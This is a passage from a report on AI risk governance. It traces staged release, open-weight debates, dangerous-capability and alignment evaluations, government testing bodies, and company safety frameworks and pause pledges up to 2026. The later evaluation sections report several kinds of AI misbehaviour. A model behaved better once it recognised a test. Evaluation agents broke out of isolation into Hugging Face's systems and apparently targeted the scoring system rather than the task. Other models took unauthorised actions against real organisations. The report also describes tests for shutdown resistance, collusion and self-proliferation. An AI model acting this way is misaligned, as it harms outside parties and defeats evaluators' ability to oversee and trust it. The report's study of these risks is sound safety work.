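Many academics who worked on language disliked the February decision. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, reported their two main complaints, that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI had kept it secret to generate hype. He rejected the first, arguing that showing something is possible can matter more than a new algorithm. He saw problems with both withholding the model and releasing it. He estimated that reproducing GPT-2 might cost around $100,000, which a foreign government could easily pay for a disinformation campaign but many small organisations that might build defences could not. A sudden release would give nobody time to prepare, like a software flaw that attackers learn about before the developer does. He said he did not know what OpenAI should do.

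The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* defended the decision, arguing that AI research could progress sustainably only if researchers considered the misuse of the models they released. Much of this debate relied on a comparison with software flaws. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) examines a weakness in that comparison. Disclosing a software flaw often helps defenders because the developer can issue a fix. There may be no equivalent fix when a model makes it easier to deceive people, so delaying its release doesn't necessarily leave anyone better protected.

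If the developer chose who got early access, outside researchers might avoid publishing unflattering results for fear of losing that access. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) therefore proposed a neutral "staged release board" to pick the recipients.

#### Whether the report influenced it

The text of OpenAI's February announcement does not name the malicious-use report, and the November report on the release does not list it among its references. However, Miles Brundage and Jack Clark worked on both the malicious-use report and the GPT-2 announcement. Howard wrote that Brundage, the malicious-use report's lead author, had been heavily involved in the release decision. In a later post on misuse, OpenAI traced its work on the subject to the 2018 malicious-use report and GPT-2.

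This evidence is stronger than the "timing only" grade because OpenAI had endorsed the mechanisms in a post about the report, and some of the same people then applied them. It is weaker than the "documented influence" grade because Howard was an outsider and OpenAI did not credit the report in its later post with shaping the decision. Adoption was partial. A few other developers, including the Allen Institute for AI and Hugging Face, also held back models in 2019, but no rule required them to.

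### GPT-3 and paid access

In June 2020, OpenAI began offering GPT-3, a much larger successor to GPT-2, through an interface that let approved customers send requests from their own software, but it did not release the weights. OpenAI gave three reasons: sales would help pay for its research, most organisations would struggle to run such a large model themselves, and it could respond to misuse more easily if it controlled access.

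This was central access licensing in practice, but only the last reason concerned security. The malicious-use report had warned about this mixture of motives, though OpenAI did state its commercial reason openly, as the report had recommended. The influence grade for paid access should be independent origin, because the report described it as an existing business model and it would have been an obvious way to sell GPT-3 even if nobody had worried about misuse.

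Keeping GPT-3's weights private slowed imitation but didn't prevent it. Anderljung and colleagues note that DeepMind seems to have had Gopher, which outperformed GPT-3 on many tests, by December 2020, about seven months after OpenAI announced GPT-3.

### Impact statements at NeurIPS

A company can control the release of its own model, but most AI research reaches the public through conferences. In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the largest, required every submission to have a section on its broader impact, including ethical aspects and possible consequences for society. The next year it replaced the section with a checklist that includes a question about whether authors have discussed potential negative effects.

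NeurIPS only partly adopted pre-publication risk assessment. The malicious-use report proposed that the assessment inform whether and how much to publish, but NeurIPS authors wrote their required statements after deciding to submit. Writing a statement might make them think harder about misuse, but the requirement did not give them a way to publish only part of a paper or share it with a trusted group first.

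In March 2018, a month after the malicious-use report, a group of computer scientists led by Brent Hecht proposed that peer reviewers should expect authors to discuss the negative effects of their work. The proposal covered computing in general and was aimed directly at peer review. The NeurIPS requirement resembles this proposal much more than it resembles the malicious-use report, so "independent origin" is the better grade.

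### The dispute over open weights

By 2023, the debate had shifted from research papers to the weights of large models. Anderljung and colleagues considered open release an important public good. It lowers the cost of using advanced AI and lets academics study models they could not afford to train, and so helps the public hold developers accountable. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* adds that people can adapt open models to languages with little written material.

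Anderljung and colleagues nonetheless wanted developers to hold back potentially dangerous frontier models until they could show that release was safe. They argued that training one of the most advanced models cost tens of millions of dollars in 2023 but running it afterwards was far cheaper, so far more people could misuse a model than could build one. Once the weights are public, the developer can't withdraw them or add new restrictions to every copy, but it can roll back a model offered only through an interface if users discover a dangerous capability months later. For models whose risks remained uncertain after testing, the paper suggested restricting transfers of the weights to high-risk parties and monitoring for perhaps 12 months.

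Two leaks supported the claim that models spread fast. In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to researchers who applied for access, and within a week people had posted them on several websites. In 2022, Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion through a hosted service, and the weights leaked 12 days later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). These cases show that limited sharing can fail quickly, but not that the leaked models caused severe harm. Anderljung and colleagues acknowledge that some of their examples of proliferation may be harmless or even beneficial.

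The strongest reply is that withholding weights also does harm. Independent researchers have to rely on a few companies, and smaller organisations may lack the tools they need to defend themselves, as Howard had argued about GPT-2. How these harms compare with the benefits of withholding depends on how much a particular model adds to what an attacker could already do.

#### What governments did

Section 4.6 of the 2023 US order required the Commerce Department to consult companies, academics and civil society about powerful models with widely available weights. NTIA, part of the department, published the resulting report in July 2024. The report found too little evidence to justify restricting the open models then available, but did not rule out restricting later ones. It recommended that the government collect evidence about risks, evaluate it, and prepare to act if necessary.

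NTIA based its assessment on marginal risk, meaning the extra risk from open weights compared with closed models and existing technology. Anderljung and colleagues used a similar standard, but they wanted developers to show that a frontier model was safe to release, while NTIA wanted evidence of danger before the government restricted anything. The order's consultation therefore did not lead the government to adopt the paper's advice on open release.

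The EU AI Act gives open models a partial exemption. Developers who publish a model's weights, architecture and usage information under a free and open-source licence are exempt from supplying some of the technical documentation that other developers must give regulators and business customers. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The exemption does not cover models that pose systemic risk, the Act's category for the most capable models. Their developers must assess and reduce serious risks however they release the models. The Act partly adopts the paper's view that frontier models need stricter treatment than smaller open ones, but it does not prohibit their release. The grade for the paper's influence on these rules is "timing only".

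US policy moved further towards openness in 2025. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan, published that July, encouraged open-source and open-weight models, partly to help American models become the global standard. It left developers to decide whether to release their models.

### Restricted access in 2026

By 2026, developers were limiting access to their most cyber-capable models, while open-weight models were months behind the best closed ones. The 2026 US order set out a voluntary scheme that gives early access first to the government and then to other trusted partners. This closely resembles what the malicious-use report had suggested for automated hacking tools eight years earlier, but it counts as partial adoption because the scheme is voluntary. The influence grade is independent origin because the idea of warning defenders first is much older than the report.

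The malicious-use report asked whether the technology gap would be large enough to stop people without access from developing the same capabilities themselves. A lag of months suggests that the gap will not stop them for long. A short lead can still help in cybersecurity if trusted organisations use it to find and fix flaws before attackers have comparable models. It helps much less where nobody maintains the vulnerable software, or where its owners are too small to get early access and too slow to install the fixes.

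## Testing models for dangerous capabilities

Deciding whether to restrict a model requires knowing what it can do. The malicious-use report by Brundage and colleagues suggested testing models through red teaming, a practice used by armed forces and computer security teams in which a "red team" attacks a system and a "blue team" sometimes defends it. The report described AI hacking tools and adversarial machine learning (fooling a model with specially designed inputs) as the best places to start. It left open how to extend the method to physical and political threats, and how to get people to act on what a red team found.

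Two years later, the verifiable-claims report by Brundage and colleagues recommended that every organisation developing AI run red team exercises. More and more companies had red teams by then, but few had staff with the right expertise. The report therefore also proposed a community of red-team professionals from different organisations, who would publish methods, study cases together and share the cost so that smaller developers could take part. It warned that competitors might not want to reveal proprietary information to each other, and that if everyone used the same methods, they could all miss the same flaws and feel safer than they were.

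### What the extreme-risks paper added

Neither of the earlier reports listed the dangers that testers of a general-purpose model should look for. Shevlane and colleagues did so in May 2023, with nine capabilities:

| Capability | What a dangerous model could do |
|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Find and exploit flaws in computer systems while avoiding detection |
| Deception | Tell believable lies, keep track of them, and impersonate a human |
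| Persuasion and manipulation | Change people's beliefs or get them to do things they otherwise wouldn't |
| Political strategy | Plan how someone could gain and use political influence |
| Weapons acquisition | Gain access to existing weapons or help to build new ones |
| Long-horizon planning | Make plans with many dependent steps and adapt them in unfamiliar settings |
| AI development | Build dangerous AI systems, or make the people who build them much more productive |
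| Situational awareness | Tell whether it is in training, under evaluation or in real use |
| Self-proliferation | Escape its environment, earn money and buy computing power to run other AI systems |

The worst scenarios would combine several of these capabilities, and a user or another AI system could supply one the model lacks. The paper's rule of thumb is that developers should treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough for extreme harm, assuming that somebody misuses it or that it acts against its developer's intent.

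Alignment evaluations instead test whether a model pursues long-term goals that nobody gave it, seeks power, resists being shut down, or colludes with other AI systems against human interests. They also test whether it resists malicious users' attempts to use its dangerous capabilities.

The paper puts both kinds of test into a schedule:

1. Before a large training run, the developer tests earlier models and small experimental ones, and tries to forecast what the new model will be able to do.
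2. During the run, researchers repeat the tests at regular intervals. If the results are worrying, they can study the cause, change the training method or settle for a weaker model.
3. Before release, the developer's own tests feed into a risk assessment, together with the work of outside researchers and auditors. Industry standards or regulation could set a minimum time for this stage.
4. After release, the developer monitors how people use the model, designs new tests for anything unexpected, and tests again before an update that could increase the risk.

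Shevlane and colleagues add that a model may need testing before a company's own staff use it, because a model that writes code could insert subtle flaws into the company's software.

Part of this scheme described what companies already did. ARC Evals, the evaluations team at the Alignment Research Center, had tested GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude for self-proliferation before their wider release. OpenAI and its outside testers had also checked whether GPT-4 could help with hacking or buy certain chemicals. At Google DeepMind, one of the paper's authors was leading work on a manipulation test, a game in which a model tries to get an unsuspecting person to say a particular word. The influence grade for tests of this kind at these companies is independent origin. The paper's contribution was to cover many more dangers and to tie the tests to decisions about training, which it called an ambitious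 blueprint.

### The 2023 US order and its definition of red teaming

Section 4.2 of the 2023 US order required developers of dual-use foundation models to give the government the results of their red-team tests and describe what they had done to make the model safer. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency for measurement and technical standards, was to write guidance on how to test. Until it did, companies that had run tests on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, influence over real or virtual events, or self-replication had to report the results.

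NIST's new AI Safety Institute published draft guidance on misuse risks in July 2024 and a second draft in January 2025. Trump revoked the order that same month, so its reporting duty was a short-lived, partial adoption of the formal reporting process proposed in the extreme-risks paper.

The order's definition of red teaming is better evidence of influence than the duty itself, because its wording and sequence of ideas match the verifiable-claims report too closely for coincidence. The report defines a red team exercise as "a structured effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities" in a plan, organisation or technical system, "often performed by dedicated 'red teams'" that adopt an attacker's methods. The order defines AI red teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system", "most often" performed by dedicated red teams using adversarial methods.

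The order's drafters may have found the 2020 report's definition of red teaming in OpenAI's March 2023 safety documentation for GPT-4, which quoted it, rather than in the report itself. The definition still gets the grade "matching wording", while the duty to report results gets the lower grade "timing only". The report's definition shaped how the order described red teaming, but the practice was much older than either document.

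### Government testing in Britain and the EU

At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, a group of governments and leading AI companies agreed that governments would help test new models before and after release. China was not part of the agreement, and companies had no obligation to hand over their models. The UK turned its Frontier AI Taskforce into the AI Safety Institute (renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025) to do this work. In late 2024, the institute and its US counterpart jointly tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release.

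This meets part of the paper's request that governments invest in outside safety evaluation. Jade Leung's post as chief technology officer of the UK AI Security Institute does not show where the idea came from, so the paper's influence is graded "timing only".

The weakness of a voluntary arrangement became clear in September 2026. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed reports that neither company would give the institute access to its new models. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit one. The institute has since tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, so access did not end altogether.

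Article 55 of the EU AI Act is the strictest adoption of the paper's ideas so far. Since August 2025, it has required developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, carry out and document adversarial testing, and reduce the risks they find. The Act leaves the details to the code of practice, which names four risks that signatories must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offence; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over the model. The first three are close to items on the paper's list, but they were already common concerns by 2025. Adoption is partial because developers mostly test their own models and the code is voluntary. Two people who co-wrote the 2023 papers helped lead the drafting of the code, but there is no distinctive shared wording, so the grade remains "timing only".

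### The US institute after 2025

In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented this as a move away from regulation "used under the guise of national security", according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. The centre still tested whether models could help with cyberattacks and with biological and chemical weapons.

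In May 2026, CAISI announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. OpenAI and Anthropic, which had worked with CAISI since 2024, had renegotiated their agreements. CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Companies often gave CAISI versions with reduced safeguards or none, which allows testers to measure a model's capabilities rather than its refusals.

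The centre then lost much of its public role. In June, Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cited a Wall Street Journal report that officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations. On 30 June, Republican Senator Ted Budd asked the White House to reverse that instruction, according to his office's press release, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026).

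By November the centre had still not resumed publishing and had no permanent head, according to an Associated Press report that N+ carried as *Preocupa Independencia de la División de EUA que Evalúa Seguridad*. The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the UK institute's budget. A White House office had recently asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. Critics feared that political appointees would alter or suppress findings to please the industry, while others hoped that being closer to the president would bring the centre more money.

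It has another new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes an order of 29 September that directs federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

### The 2026 US order

The 2026 US order gave national security agencies the leading role in testing. It requires several agencies to develop a classified process for measuring AI models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and defends secret government networks, then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models", using a threshold that may also be secret.

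A developer can ask whether a model it is building qualifies. If it does, the developer can voluntarily give the government access for up to 30 days, and the government helps choose the trusted partners who get the model next. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) notes that a May draft allowed up to 90 days, which some people in the industry wanted to cut to 14. The government cannot veto the release when the period ends, and WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* (2026) stresses that developers still decide when to release.

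The order gave agencies 60 days to design the scheme, and the White House went through the result with companies on 4 August. It did not publish the document, so what outsiders know comes from people who attended or received briefings. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported the main terms:

- A covered model is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks, but the framework does not clearly define the last two conditions.
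- Open models are outside the scheme.
- The government keeps a submitted model in a high-security environment and logs who has access to it.
- Officials from several agencies carry out the review, and they want models that are close to release.

In late August, the NSA's deputy director would not say which companies were taking part in the scheme (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). The framework was still unpublished on 10 September (CBS News, 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). The scheme exists and some companies have agreed to it, but outsiders cannot tell how many models have gone through it or whether a review has changed anything.

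The order adopts a narrow version of what Shevlane and colleagues proposed, covering one of their nine capabilities. It sets a maximum time for testing before release, whereas they suggested a minimum. They wanted testing to start before training, but the order provides for a review of nearly finished models, which is too late to affect how a company trains them. The exclusion of open models is harder to defend, because testing before release matters most for models whose release can't be undone. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, pointed out that the exclusion also leaves out Chinese open-weight models that are close to the American frontier.

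There is a good argument for some of the secrecy. The extreme-risks paper advised testers to keep some evaluations private, because developers could otherwise train a model to pass them, and warned that published results might encourage others to seek the same dangerous capability. These concerns are a reason to hide test questions and some results, but a much weaker reason to hide who takes part or which models the rules cover. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group quoted by Nolan, argued that a rulebook for protecting the public does not work if only technology companies know what it contains.

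The order is graded as a partial adoption with an independent origin. Before the order was issued, CyberScoop described it as formalising the access that companies already gave to US and UK testing bodies. Press reports in May named a more immediate cause, the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos model.

### Two recent government tests

Zero Energy is the UK institute's hardest cyber range, a simulated computer network that testers ask a model to break into. In April 2026 the institute had tested Claude Mythos Preview on an easier range, a small and weakly defended network. Zero Energy has stronger security controls, and its designers did not deliberately leave a way in. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* reports that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Both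 Astra models found routes that the institute had not known about.

The testers had switched off the cyber safeguards, so the result does not show what an ordinary customer could get the models to do. The range was also an imperfect copy of a company's live network. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned that the result does not show that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team. He added that many real networks may be less secure than the simulated one.

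DualChem is a chemistry test that addresses how much a model helps a user who may have bad intentions. Scale AI built it in partnership with the US institute and published it in October 2026. Its 600 expert-written questions cover knowledge that could be used for good or harm. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports results for about 30 models. They typically answered about 50% of the questions correctly, and the best answered roughly 67% correctly.

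Models usually answered questions even when they identified a possible harmful use. The researchers had expected more refusals where the risk was high and the benefit low, but did not find that pattern. Many of the questions are deliberately ambiguous, so answering one is not necessarily a mistake.

### Alignment tests came later

Both tests mainly concern capabilities, which are easier to measure than how a model tends to behave. Breaking into a simulated network once shows that a model has the ability, but behaving well in a thousand tests does not prove that it will behave well in the next situation. Shevlane and colleagues expected alignment evaluations to be harder for this reason. For example, a model might say that it does not mind being shut down, but try to prevent it when it has a real chance. They hoped researchers would eventually study the inner workings of models as well as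 their behaviour.

Leading companies mostly began alignment testing in 2025. Anthropic published a broad alignment assessment with Claude Opus 4 in May, and over the summer Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models. Under the EU code of practice, published in July, developers should consider a model's tendencies as well as its capabilities.

The incidents of 2026 increased the pressure. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) said that the company now requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, and safety reviews before staff use a model and again before its release. This is close to the workflow in the extreme-risks paper, including its advice about internal use. But OpenAI acknowledges that it cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm, so it relies heavily on isolation and monitoring during training. The extreme-risks paper aimed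 to establish with high confidence that a very capable model is not dangerously misaligned, which by OpenAI's own account is not yet possible.

US policy has barely begun to address alignment evaluations. The 2026 US order calls only for tests of cyber capabilities. The White House accord that six technology companies signed in September is voluntary, but it covers how models behave. At a meeting on 3 December, the signatories agreed to announce by the end of the year how they would "monitor the alignment of models around critical areas", according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The stated purpose is to stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways, which is only a small part of what the paper meant by alignment. Overall, alignment evaluations have been partly adopted, and the only evidence that the paper influenced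 this is the timing.

### When tests mislead or cause harm

The extreme-risks paper warned that a model might recognise a test and behave well only during it. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, reported an experiment that suggests this is a practical problem. They trained OpenAI's o3 model not to break rules covertly, and the rate of covert rule-breaking in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the trained model also wrote more often in its reasoning that it might be in a test, and the researchers found that this awareness made it behave better. Some of the improvement might therefore disappear in real use. Reading a model's reasoning can expose such cases, and OpenAI now checks how reliably its monitors can do this. The method works only while models write down what they are considering.

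Another of the paper's warnings is about overtrust, which means releasing a risky model because it passed its tests. Nobody knows how often this has happened. The US scheme creates the conditions for overtrust because it covers only one kind of danger and outsiders can't see the threshold or the results. Some open-weight developers told Nolan that customers may come to prefer closed models as "government-approved". Those customers would be treating a cyber review as proof of general safety.

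The best evidence concerns harm during testing. The paper gave a mild example, in which evaluators testing GPT-4 used the model to write deceptive messages to a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people for odd jobs. The paper warned that a badly managed test could cause much more serious harm, and recommended that developers tightly control a model's access to networks.

In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's agents (AI models that carry out tasks on their own) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, the successor to ARC Evals, investigated and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. The agents were supposed to work in isolation but had found a way to communicate. METR concluded that they seemed to be mainly trying to understand how the evaluation scored them. The test failed because it harmed an outside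 company and, if METR is right, also because the agents were working on the scoring system rather than the task.

Nolan reports that Anthropic and Meta, like OpenAI, disclosed break-ins by their models during safety tests, and that both blamed wrongly configured test environments. During its own evaluations in July, the UK institute recorded 19 unauthorised actions aimed at real people and organisations, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. These actions came from a few connected behaviours rather than 19 separate incidents, and the researchers do not fully understand why the models turned to real targets.

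The UK institute had deliberately given the models internet access and turned off important safeguards. This was a reasonable way to find out what they could do, but it made the test dangerous. Shevlane and colleagues wanted evaluations that bring out a model's hidden abilities and are safe to run, but these aims conflict more as models improve. Cutting off internet access may lead testers to underestimate a model, while leaving it on means relying on controls that the model may be able to defeat. The institute is now building new network controls and real-time monitoring, and OpenAI has decided to train its frontier models without live internet access.

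## Company rules that tie training and release to test results

A dangerous-capability evaluation protects people only if the developer acts on the result, and a company with a launch date and pressure from investors has reasons to judge the result acceptable. Both 2023 papers therefore recommended that developers decide in advance which findings would make them halt training or release.

In the extreme-risks paper, Shevlane and colleagues propose that a company delay or pause a training run if the test results are "sufficiently concerning", but they do not define that phrase. They are more specific about how a company can make pausing easier. It should have other useful work ready for the idle computers and avoid promising customers or investors a firm release date for a particular model.

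The frontier-regulation paper concentrates on release. Anderljung and colleagues sort models into four levels of risk and illustrate each one with an example from biology:

| Assessed risk | Example | What the developer should do |
|---|---|---|
| No severe risk | A chatbot that answers primary-school biology questions and some secondary-school ones | Release it without extra restrictions |
| No severe risk found, but real uncertainty | An assistant that reads and combines scientific papers as well as a person, but has no new insights | Keep the weights from high-risk parties and watch for signs of danger |
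| Some severe risks, but some safe uses | An assistant that helps create vaccines but, without safeguards, could also predict which pathogens would escape them | Check who the users are, restrict fine-tuning, ban some uses and test the safeguards |
| Severe risk | An assistant that can design a pathogen capable of a COVID-scale pandemic and order its manufacture by itself | Do not release it, protect it from theft and consider deleting it |

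At the second level, the concern is that fine-tuning or extra tools might make a model that is good at reading papers more dangerous. At the third, the same skill can be used to design vaccines or pathogens, so the risk depends on whether safeguards can separate the two uses. A model belongs at the fourth level when the developer cannot reduce the risk with "sufficiently high confidence", but the paper does not specify how much confidence is sufficient. It suggests repeating a lighter version of the assessment about every three months, since a model's level can change after release.

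In the survey of 51 experts that the paper cites, 93% thought that leading developers should pause if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities.

### The White House commitments

Two weeks after the frontier-regulation paper appeared, seven companies made a set of commitments at the White House. Eight more companies joined in September 2023, and Apple joined in July 2024. They promised to test models internally and externally, share information about risks, protect unreleased weights, reward outsiders who report flaws, help people recognise AI-generated content, report publicly on what their models can and cannot do, research risks to society, and apply AI to problems such as climate change and cancer. None of these commitments specifies a test result that should stop a release.

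The promises first applied only to models more powerful than GPT-4 and every other model already released. In September the White House changed the threshold to models more powerful than the company's own best, so the promises could also cover new models from companies well behind the frontier.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) split the commitments into 30 indicators and gave each of the 16 companies one point or none on each. It counted only what a company had itself published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, scored lowest, at 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum had the six highest scores.

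The companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, with an average of 17% and eleven scores of zero. But some signatories mostly do not develop models, and others may have good reasons not to disclose their security measures. The study is therefore better evidence of what companies disclosed than of how safely they behaved. It also does not show whether the commitments changed what high-scoring companies did. Wang and colleagues blame the design of the commitments, which assigned nobody to check them, and suggest that companies report within six months on what they have done.

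The commitments partly adopt the 2023 papers' recommendations on testing and outside scrutiny. This report grades the papers' influence as "timing only" because the White House met the heads of leading companies on 4 May 2023, before either paper came out, and several companies were already inviting outside testers.

### From Bletchley Park to the first frameworks

In October 2023, the UK government published *Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety*, a non-binding catalogue of nine practices. Six of them roughly repeat the White House commitments. One of the additions is "responsible capability scaling", which means deciding in advance which safeguards each risk requires, and stopping if they are not ready. Leading companies published their own policies in time for the summit. When Schuett and colleagues later discussed how to turn safety practices into regulation, they covered the same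 nine and also put scaling first.

By then Anthropic had published such a policy, its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023. It sets out a series of AI Safety Levels, modelled on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens. A model that substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse would reach the third level and need much stronger security and safeguards. Anthropic promised to pause training if it could not meet the standard that its models' capabilities required.

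OpenAI's Preparedness Framework followed in December 2023. Like the frontier-regulation paper it has four levels, which makes the two easy to compare. These are OpenAI's definitions for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons:

| Level | What the model can do | Rule, judged after safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Give about as much help as a textbook or search engine | May be released |
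| Medium | Noticeably help existing experts to create known threats | May be released |
| High | Help an expert to develop a new kind of threat, or someone with basic training to create a threat | No release, but development may continue |
| Critical | Help an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, help anyone to create a known one, or do all the work without human intervention | No further development |

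The top levels are very similar, since both describe a model that could take a weapon from design to production by itself. OpenAI's rule at that level was stricter because it stopped development, while the paper allows cautious further experiments in consultation with independent experts. OpenAI's scheme has no equivalent to the paper's level for uncertain cases, so OpenAI would still have to assign a model with inconclusive results to one of its four levels. OpenAI dropped the Low and Medium levels in April 2025 and kept the other two.

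Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. It defines "critical capability levels" for several kinds of risk, but its wording on pauses was weaker from the start. If the available safeguards were inadequate, the company "may" pause release or development.

The companies partly adopted the papers' advice in all three frameworks. The frameworks resemble the papers in structure but not in distinctive wording, so the influence grade is "timing only", although the people involved make a connection plausible. ARC Evals, then part of co-author Paul Christiano's research organisation, advised Anthropic on its policy and promoted the idea to other developers. Citations in the frameworks would add little evidence of influence, because the companies' own staff had helped to write the papers. Anthropic took its scale of levels from laboratory biosafety, independently of the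 papers.

### Seoul and the EU code

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. They agreed to set thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. No other large group of companies has accepted as clear a version of the papers' rule. The signatories were to publish their frameworks by the Paris summit in February 2025, and twelve have done so.

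The EU code of practice of July 2025 made the promise part of a legal regime. A company that follows the code must give the EU's AI Office a safety and security framework. The framework must set out risk levels, based on what a model can do, and the safeguards for each level. The company may proceed only if it judges the risk acceptable. California's SB 53 imposes a similar duty.

Adoption is partial because the companies still choose most of the thresholds themselves. Anderljung helped draft the code, but the influence grade stays at "timing only" because by then the commission's experts could also draw on the Seoul commitments and a dozen existing frameworks.

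### What the frameworks actually promise

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

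On whether a company has a clear policy to stop if its safeguards fall short, nobody scored more than 50%. Four companies reached that mark, each with a gap in its promise:

- OpenAI would "halt further development" at its Critical level, but its framework does not cover withdrawing a model already in use.
- Anthropic would pause the training of more capable models, but used weaker language about release.
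- Meta would stop if its safeguards failed, but only for a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. A model that merely matched a dangerous competitor might not count.
- xAI wrote that it "may temporarily fully shut down" a system whose risks were "material and unjustifiable".

The thresholds were also vague. Many frameworks refer to "meaningful uplift", or significant extra help for an attacker, without saying how much help counts. None of the twelve gives a proper numerical target for safeguards, such as a limit on the share of attempts to get around them that succeed. One of OpenAI's thresholds for AI that improves AI is unusually precise. It is reached if progress equal to a new generation of models takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and that pace lasts for several months.

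These scores are low partly because Stelling and colleagues set a high standard. AI companies have had a few years to develop practices that took aviation and nuclear power decades, and some of the methods needed may not exist yet. The scores also measure written promises, and a company may behave better or worse than its documents suggest. But vague promises are still a problem because nobody can catch a company breaking one. Companies can also weaken or drop commitments. Between February and August 2025, xAI replaced "would" with "may" in several places and dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards, without a clear justification.

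For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, seven experts graded nine companies on evidence gathered up to 3 June. For safety frameworks, they gave Anthropic a B-, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C and Meta a C-. The other five got a D or worse. Z.ai, which had signed the Seoul commitments under its former name, Zhipu AI, still had no published framework, and Mistral, another signatory, received a failing grade.

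The institute campaigns for stricter limits on AI, and it awards credit to companies that endorsed a statement on superintelligence it organised in October 2025. This calls for some caution about the overall grades, but it matters less for the framework grades. One of the seven judges, Robert Trager, also co-wrote the frontier-regulation paper.

### The retreat from unilateral pauses

Before 2026, thresholds mainly led companies to add safeguards. In May 2025, Anthropic applied its third safety level to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would help people make weapons. In July, OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent as High risk for biology. Both companies released their models with extra safeguards. The papers recommend this when safeguards can handle the risk, so releasing the models without a pause was consistent with the rule.

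In February 2026, Anthropic removed its pledge to pause unilaterally from version 3 of its policy. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic publicly explained its reasons at length, and Stelling and colleagues contrast this favourably with the unexplained changes at other companies.

The case for the change is that a careful developer who stops alone may let a less careful one take the lead. Critics can reply that a pledge to stop matters most when competitors are close behind, and the new policy doesn't hold Anthropic to the pledge in that situation. Part of the pledge was already conditional. Under an earlier version, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if a competitor reached a dangerous capability without equivalent protection, since Anthropic's own contribution to the risk would then be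 small. OpenAI's framework has a similar clause. If several companies rely on such clauses, one careless developer can lead all of them to lower their standards.

The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) described this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a lasting replacement. By June, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had expressed support for the option of a pause, but only if companies in several countries, including China, stopped together on terms everyone could verify. Nobody offered to pause first or specified what would start or end a pause.

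The retreat supports the frontier-regulation paper's argument against relying on self-regulation, but it does not show that the paper's preferred remedies would work better.

### What stopped training and release in 2026

Within six months of Anthropic's policy change, companies did start to pause, each on its own:

| Date in 2026 | What the company stopped | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | OpenAI: internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls | A threshold: OpenAI could not rule out that the model was at the Critical level for cyber offence |
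| Announced 18 August | OpenAI: two weeks of training to prepare its latest models for release | The Hugging Face incident, with the Critical threshold also in question |
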